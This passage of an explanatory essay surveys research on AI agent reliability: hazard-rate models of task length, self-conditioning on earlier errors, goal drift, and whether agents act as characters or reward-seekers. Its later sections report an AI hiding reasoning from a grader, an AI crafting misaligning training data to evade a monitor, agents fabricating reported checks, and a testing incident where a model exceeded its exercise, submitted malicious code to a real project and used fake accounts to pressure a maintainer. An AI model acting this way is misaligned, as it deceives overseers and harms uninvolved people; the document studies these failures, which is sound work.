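Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His model fitted the results for AI agents about as well as METR's curve did, with one parameter instead of two.

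A constant hazard fit human performance less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implied a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He took the constant hazard of AI agents as indirect evidence that their tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

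### When the hazard falls

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind in February 2026. The month before, Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter to the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) as the task goes on. When k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

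The shape was below 1 for every AI model Hamilton tested, and about 0.37 for people. Ord describes the AI models' values as clustered around 0.6, while *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Ord was persuaded because every model's shape was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer AI models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout, while the shape hardly changed.

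The shape makes a large difference to reliability. The table applies three shapes to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Shape | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes | 9% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |

A lower shape is better for very long tasks and worse for short ones that need high reliability. It also lengthens the wait for that reliability. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the shape stays the same, the 99% horizon would reach 10 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, and about three years after it at a shape of 0.6.

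The data aren't enough to determine which of these forecasts is right. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two are similar for mid-range success rates. But the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Applying that ratio to the half-minute in the table would give a log-logistic estimate of about 10 minutes. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

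These curves are also least trustworthy for very short tasks. At the human shape of 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which is too short to be a task. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If a scoring fault made 1% of the tasks impossible to pass, no agent could score above 99%.

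### Why a falling hazard doesn't show recovery

METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow the risk within a single run. A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that agents settle into a task or correct their mistakes.

The earlier model makes no mistakes on half its tasks and has a 2% risk of error at every token on the rest, so its average hazard at the first token is 1%. By the 200th token, most runs on the difficult tasks have failed. The surviving runs are nearly all on easy tasks, and the average hazard has fallen by a factor of almost 30, to about 0.035%. This happens even though no task became safer as it went on and the model never corrected an error.

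Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have this effect. The human curve could show the same effect because it combines people of different ability.

Repeated runs show that METR's tasks differ a lot in difficulty for a given agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would end the same way only about 3% of the time.

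Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this difficulty for each of the 228 tasks and found that it increases little between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This fits poorly with a constant hazard per minute, under which a task ten times as long should always carry ten times the risk.

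Zhao shows that if tasks differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape, a falling curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 implies only that the true shape within a task is 0.6 or higher. The hazard within a task could be falling (a shape of 0.6), constant (1) or rising steeply (2). With the right mixture of easy and hard tasks, each of these shapes gives exactly the same curve, so no amount of data with one run per task could distinguish them.

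Running each task several times helps test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, whatever the mixture of tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Under Zhao's assumptions, that corresponds to a shape of about 1.6, which would mean the hazard rises within a task. Another recent analysis of repeated runs also found shapes above 1.

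### The same steps in a longer task

Those estimates also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. If the first hour is harder, success will fall more steeply with length, and the hazard may seem to rise within a run when it doesn't. METR's data can't rule this out, because each task has only one length.

Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by one given value and adds another, then does the same to the result with the next pair of values. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems of each length, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

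The result held on three other sets of problems. In one of them, a different model, gpt-oss-20b, worked on chains of 48 and 96 steps, and its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the 96-step chains.

Compounding can't explain this gap, since both versions had the same number of earlier steps where errors could occur. Zhao found that the main cause for Qwen3-8B was the length of the input. When the prompt listed the values for all 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 results, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than when it listed values for only 24 steps. Asking for all 48 results lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop.

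The error rate also rose within the 48-step runs. If an agent's chance of error at each step is constant and it completes 24 steps in 87% of runs, it should complete 48 in about 76%. Zhao's figures for the first set of problems imply that Qwen3-8B got all 48 steps right in at most 22% of runs. LeCun's formula, with an error rate taken from short problems, would have greatly overestimated the success rate on this task.

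Both models are small and had to do all the arithmetic in writing, with no verifier. An agent that could run code would do the calculation in a few lines, and 24 more steps would hardly change its chance of success.

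## What happens when a model reads its own mistakes

In Zhao's chains of arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made errors more often as a run went on. This may be because a mistake stays in the context, where it can influence every later token.

A good predictor of text should treat a mistake as evidence about what comes next. Suppose half the arithmetic worksheets in the training data come from careful writers, who get 1% of their answers wrong, and half from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. The first answer on a worksheet then has a 15.5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the writer is almost certainly careless, and the chance that the second answer is wrong rises to 29%. If the first answer is right, that chance falls to 13%.

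A base model that has learned these worksheets well will therefore make more mistakes after a mistake, even one of its own, because it receives its own tokens as input in the same form as anyone else's. This differs from exposure bias because the context is familiar, and the model continues it as a careless writer would.

### Repetition loops

The simplest case is a model that keeps repeating the same sentence. In Sebastian Raschka's example, a model has written "The main reason is" twice. The context now contains a repeated pattern, which can make a third copy more likely than the second was.

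*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured the probability a model gives to the tokens of a sentence after that sentence has been repeated by hand in the context. The probability rose almost steadily with the number of repetitions, both in these contexts and in loops that the model had generated.

Small increases in each token's probability make a loop much harder to leave. If the repeated sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, it will write another exact copy 12% of the time. At 0.99 per token the figure is 82%, and at 0.999 it is 98%.

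Models repeat themselves partly because training text contains a lot of repetition, such as lists and standard phrases, so copying a pattern is often a good prediction. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that more than one mechanism inside the model sustains repetition. Raschka adds causes outside the model, such as a programming error that inserts the whole response into the context again.

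Changing the decoding settings can help with repetition loops. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but a strong one damages code and names like "New York", which have to repeat. A higher temperature may let the model leave the loop, but too high a temperature produces a different kind of bad text.

### Defending a false start

In 2023 Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues described a less obvious form of the same feedback, called snowballing. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims when it was shown them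 separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

The models made many avoidable false claims because they had to choose the first word before writing any working, and the explanation then followed from that word.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of one answer on the next in 22 open-weight models. Each model received a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and Armstrong filled in either "Yes" or "No" as its answer. The model then answered a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two conversations differed in only one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from that token.

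The model's first answer shifted its second, even though nobody had asked it to be consistent. For some pairs of questions, the first answer made the same answer more likely, and for others the opposite one. Armstrong also found a single direction in each model's internal vectors that accounted for most of the effect. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the shift, while removing a random direction left most of it.

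Answers about the same thing should often agree, so this kind of influence isn't always a fault, but it becomes a problem when the first answer is wrong.

### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes as a task goes on, even when every step is easy. Each model received a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt supplied all the data and the words came in order, so the model needed no outside knowledge or plan. It had to write the new total without reasoning first.

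The words and values below come from the paper's sample prompt, while the model's answers are invented:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Was this step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 47 | No |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | Yes |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −49 | Yes |

Sinha and colleagues scored the runs in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far, so this run counts as a failure from turn 2 onwards. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model correctly updated its previous total, so turns 3 and 4 count as correct.

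In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty came mainly from keeping a running total while looking up new values.

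Turn accuracy also fell, which a constant error rate can't explain. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They kept the number of turns and the format the same across histories.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

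Larger models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it. This is possibly because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when the context contains correct examples and hurts when it contains wrong answers.

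The researchers planted errors in the model's history, so the results are strong evidence that errors in the context cause further errors. The results don't show how large the effect is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how many errors to plant.

### Why reasoning helped

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

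- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue the context in the most likely way.
- The software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The reasoning that the researchers inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the reasoning models differed from the others in both respects. Some results support the second, though. When Gemma3 12B, which wasn't trained to reason in this way, could see only the most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. Limiting the history suits a running sum, where the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but a coding agent can't safely discard most of its run.

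Gemma3 models prompted to write out their reasoning still got worse as their history contained more errors. In that test the earlier reasoning stayed in the context, and the researchers had to generate it artificially, so it may have looked unnatural to the models. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first but filled its context sooner. It hardly changed the results of the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check.

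Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in one turn and still give the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

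### Wrong answers in front of newer models

Later experiments with other tasks suggest that reasoning doesn't always protect a model. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a problem and one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Most of these attempts came from other models. The table shows accuracy on 13 of the harder problems from the 2025 AIME competition, with 16 answers per problem.

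| Model | No failed attempt | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The open-weight models lost a lot of accuracy, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most six points. The small losses are uncertain because the test had only 13 problems.

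Open-weight models still did worse on most tests even when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong. Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason using a puzzle where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. They found that the models tried new calculations but stayed too close to the failed one. The new calculations resembled it in structure more than calculations made from scratch did.

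This may also be why the Qwen3 reasoning models ignored wrong totals in the running sum. A failed solution to a mathematics problem contains a whole approach that a model can copy, but a bare total does not.

A model can make its answers worse by revising them. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell when it repeatedly revised its own previous attempt, but rose when it wrote many separate answers and the researchers took the most common one.

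In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. On geometry questions, accuracy fell by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell by 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer instead, so the problem isn't limited to mistakes in the model's own turns.

Smaller models repeated the planted answer more often as the number of wrong turns grew. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, 70% of Gemma-2-9B's mistakes matched the planted answer after two wrong turns, and 99% did after ten. If it had chosen among the three wrong options at random, about a third would have matched. In these tests nobody told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, so some of the repetition may come from a tendency to stay consistent.

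Training on planted errors reduced self-conditioning. With three wrong answers in its context, Gemma-2-2B scored 55% on a set of school science questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 71%, and reinforcement learning with planted errors raised it to 88%. For Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score. These results count against the idea that rewarding right answers is enough to remove self-conditioning, although both models are small. Training on planted errors didn't reliably help models fix their own failed attempts, since a model that has failed a problem may be unable to solve it.

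Models often reach the right answer despite an error in the middle of their chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took problems that models had solved, changed one step of the written reasoning and made the models continue from there. They corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer.

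### Agents that derail

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in agents, because there is usually more than one reasonable next step. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a shopping task and 48% on the household game ALFWorld. These are rough judgements made by hand, and an agent might also repeat a failed action because it can't come up with a better one.

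*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models manage a simulated vending machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees, each of which is a simple task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

According to the news site The Decoder, the agent typically reaches a wrong conclusion about its situation, for example that an order has arrived when it hasn't, and then gets stuck in a loop or abandons the business. Backlund and Petersson found that agents rarely recovered from such loops. Failures weren't clearly connected to when the context became full, so simple loss of memory is an unlikely explanation. A false belief that stays in the context fits better, but Backlund and Petersson didn't remove those beliefs to see whether the agents would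 recover.

Current models do much better on a successor test, where an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Averages this high would be unlikely if many runs collapsed early, but they don't measure how often an agent made a mistake and then recovered.

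### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from its instructions without making any obvious error, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news and emails from stakeholders that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

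All four models drifted from their goals to some extent, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues link drift to models' growing tendency to follow patterns in their context as the context gets longer. Once an agent has bought several polluting companies, the record of those purchases is a pattern it can continue.

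*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the others showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of trading, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the emails and news, continued the drift. Models that reasoned first generally did better, but only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently across the versions of the test.

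Those histories came from a different model, but in another experiment each model continued its own run. After 15 rounds, the researchers changed the goal in its instructions from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The earlier trades were correct when the models made them, so a record of correct behaviour can also mislead an agent once its instructions change.

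### Mistakes that become part of the work

An agent's mistake can last even if it doesn't affect the model's general accuracy. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a database table and forgets to leave out deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so every total is too high even if the agent does each analysis perfectly.

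This is different from self-conditioning because clearing the context wouldn't fix it. A new agent that opened the same table would get the same inflated totals. The files can also be correct while the context contains a false statement about them. In another of their examples, a command fails without an error message, and the agent continues as if it had worked.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced where faults entered 95 failed runs. In 71 of them, the first fault was in the agent's information about the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a conclusion about what a web page contained. Only two faults began in the environment. About a quarter of the faults were fabrications. For example, an agent reported a check it had never made, or called a tool with a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" and the tool returned a success message.

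These counts depend on difficult judgements. In the longer runs, the labels for where a fault began agreed to within one step only 45% of the time. The counts still suggest that an early mistake is most dangerous when the agent records it as a fact, because nothing then prompts the agent to check it in later steps.

### When the environment reports the error

Agents recover much more often when they get an external signal that an action failed. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 14 current models for seven hours in a survival game where they gathered food, made equipment, built houses and fought monsters. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate, and every agent that tried to build in a forbidden place eventually found a permitted one. All but one of those that lacked materials or lost a fight later succeeded at a similar task.

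Some recoveries were very inefficient. MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid building sites and succeeded only 7 times. Stronger models tended to change their programs soon after a rejection, while weaker ones often kept trying until something worked.

The same agents often missed things that produced no error message. A finished house needed a door lock, which took two units of wood and one of stone, and the instructions for it were on the same page as those for the house. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 built all 37 parts of the house but never added the lock. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder did add it. Each model had only one run, so this is weak evidence about which is more careful. It does show that even strong agents can leave a job unfinished when no error message appears.

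When a command fails without an error message, it looks like a step that worked, so a likely continuation builds on it. The same command followed by "invalid site" looks like the start of a correction, which is a common pattern in text about programming. The message also gives the agent much more new information than a bare statement that the attempt was wrong, which may be why such statements did little to help the models Cheng and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that models don't reliably correct their reasoning without outside information.

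Researchers have not yet established how strongly current agents condition on their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues controlled the errors precisely, but they tested models from 2025 on arithmetic. The studies of newer agents used more realistic tasks but mostly didn't control the errors. A more direct test would be to stop an agent partway through a task, make two copies of its context, and correct the mistaken statements in one of them. If the agent then continued from each copy with the same files, any difference in the results would come from the mistakes in the text.

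## Whether an agent is best understood as a character in a text

In the worksheet example, one wrong answer was evidence of a careless writer, so a good predictor assigned a higher probability to further mistakes. It could use text in the same way as evidence of a writer's honesty or aims. Some researchers therefore argue that a chatbot or agent is best understood as a character whose lines the model is writing. A rival view is that reinforcement learning has shaped agents to do whatever scores well, whether or not anyone in the training text ever behaved like that. The two views lead to different expectations about what an agent will do in a situation its developers didn't foresee.

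### The argument from prediction

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the argument as Anthropic researchers see it. It has four steps:

1. People write text for reasons, so predicting it well requires some model of what the writer, or a character in a story, believes and wants.
2. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of author, and the context determines which kind it continues.
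3. Developers present a conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines.
4. Post-training makes some versions of the Assistant more likely, such as a helpful and accurate one, and others less likely.

In a story used to illustrate the first step, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 had David write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

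The third step shows how much the model's behaviour depends on the format of its input. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation markers, it continued the request as if it were a line in a code file instead of writing a poem. Post-training had mostly changed what the model writes when it is writing as the Assistant.

The idea predates Anthropic's version. In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that a language model can infer the goals and beliefs of a text's likely author and use them to continue the text. "Simulators", an essay published that year under the name janus, distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot's conduct as role play, so that people can use words like "wants" without implying that the model has human wants. In "the void", from 2025, the pseudonymous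 nostalgebraist argued that developers had specified the Assistant so thinly that models had to fill in much of its character themselves.

The first three steps are fairly safe. The fourth is contested, because post-training might do more than choose among characters the model could already write.

### What a training example implies about its writer

If the fourth step is right, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of person would have written it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found what they called emergent misalignment after training models to put security flaws in code when users had asked only for ordinary programs. In unrelated conversations, the models expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world.

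A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant and then sees it insert a flaw that nobody asked for:

| Kind of writer | Probability before | Chance of inserting the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 95% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Careless | 4% | 5% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 63% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The malicious writer becomes the most likely, and a malicious writer would also say malicious things about other subjects.

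If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a security course, all three writers would have supplied it about equally often, so the example would barely have changed the probabilities. Experimental results are consistent with this. When researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned.

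Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all fine-tuning as updating on evidence. But other results follow the same pattern. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

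Some of what models write also seems to come from fiction about AI. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example in stories and essays about dangerous AI, and Anthropic's post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer.

A more recent study fits this account less neatly. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (October 2026) told Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor that screens for harmful content. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad conduct in fiction and role play.

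The character account can explain why stories affect a model at all. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. By that reasoning, a fictional frame should have protected the small model, but it didn't. However, Claude had searched specifically for data with this effect, so the study is not evidence that ordinary novels have it too.

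### Character traits inside the model

If post-training selects a character, the model's internal vectors for that character should resemble those it uses for people in its training text. Researchers have looked for this resemblance with the same methods they used to find planned rhymes.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues (not the group that trained models on high-entropy tokens) compared GPT-4o before and after training that made it broadly misaligned. Of the features that had become more active, one had the strongest control over the misaligned behaviour. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training had apparently drawn on a feature the model already had.

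Chen and colleagues found directions in models' internal vectors for traits such as "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions to a model's vectors made the model show the trait. Training data, instructions and examples in the context all shifted the vectors along the same directions, as the account predicts if each is a way of choosing a character.

Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activations that measures how much a model behaves like an AI assistant. The direction also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end made it stop identifying as an assistant, and some emotional conversations caused a similar drift without any intervention.

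These experiments changed the models' behaviour, so they are stronger evidence than a probe would be. They don't show that an agent is only a character. A system pursuing some other goal could use the same representation of deceit whenever it had to write something deceitful. Marks and colleagues add that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find them more often than new ones. One comparison of base and post-trained models found that under 1% of features were new, but Meng and colleagues' token swaps showed that changes in a few places can account for most of a model's improvement.

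### Whether anything beyond the character has aims

People who accept the character account disagree most about the model behind the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions:

- **The operating system.** The model has no aims. It runs the Assistant as a computer runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the Assistant.
- **The router.** Post-training has added a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. The choice may serve a goal that none of the characters has.
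- **The shoggoth.** The model is an alien agent, named after a monster from horror fiction, and the Assistant is a mask. The agent could drop the mask if its own goals required it.

In their example of a router, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is misled even though Bob sincerely doesn't know the answer. Someone who studied only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

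One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the Assistant isn't writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the user would ask the Assistant a probability question about dice, and if it landed tails, the user would ask for a program to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

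The post-trained model no longer simply predicts text, because the outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task the Assistant prefers. But each position can explain the result. The model itself may have acquired the preference, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure which position is right.

The account given by Marks and colleagues is also hard to refute in places. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a coherent Assistant and failed, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be true, but if every unhumanlike act counts as a failed portrayal, no such act can be evidence against the theory.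 To make it testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which failures they expect.

### Conduct that serves the reward

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to imitate. Programs that started from random parameters, with no human games to copy, learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Their moves served the goal of winning, which did not come from an author in a training text.

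Language models start from human text, so Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters the models can already write, because that is simpler than building a new kind of agent from nothing. They had the impression, without measuring it, that the character account predicted conduct no worse during 2025, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year. They accept that much larger training runs could weaken the account.

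Outcome rewards could shape an agent's beliefs as well as its actions. Suppose an agent practises breaking into a simulated network and, in each of four runs, finds a computer that might belong to an outsider. In two runs it concludes that the computer is part of the exercise, carries on and earns 1 point. In the other two it stops, to be safe, and earns nothing. GRPO would make the sentence "this must be part of the exercise" more likely, even if the agent's reasons for it were poor.

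An agent trained like this could acquire a habit of reaching convenient conclusions without representing the reward. More worryingly, it could work out what a grader will accept and aim for that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode of this second kind, in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader and left that reasoning out of its written notes. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents came from earlier internal versions of the model.

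Even this case doesn't rule out the character account, since students who cheat in exams are familiar characters. Evidence for the reward account has to go beyond bad conduct and show an agent acting to raise its score where no plausible character would.

### An attack on a real project

An incident in July 2026 comes closer to such a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was running a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

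In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. In its reasoning, it had called the people it was targeting "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

If Mythos 5 had reasonably mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, neither account would have much to explain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing what the model had in its context:

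1. They took the summary that compaction produced just before the model submitted the malicious code, and reworded the parts that described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

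With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack or preparations for it in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Correcting the false statements in its context therefore wasn't enough to make it stop, although the model may have been continuing the attack that the summary still described as in progress.

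Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm someone. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The size of this gap depended on the question. When asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that since other ways into the network were blocked, this one must be intended. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

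### Which account explains the attack better

The character account offers some possible explanations. People rationalise, and text is full of characters who condemn an act and then commit it. The context may also have evoked different characters, a determined hacker during the task and a careful adviser in response to a question. The trading agents that continued another model's drift show how strongly a record of past actions can influence the next action.

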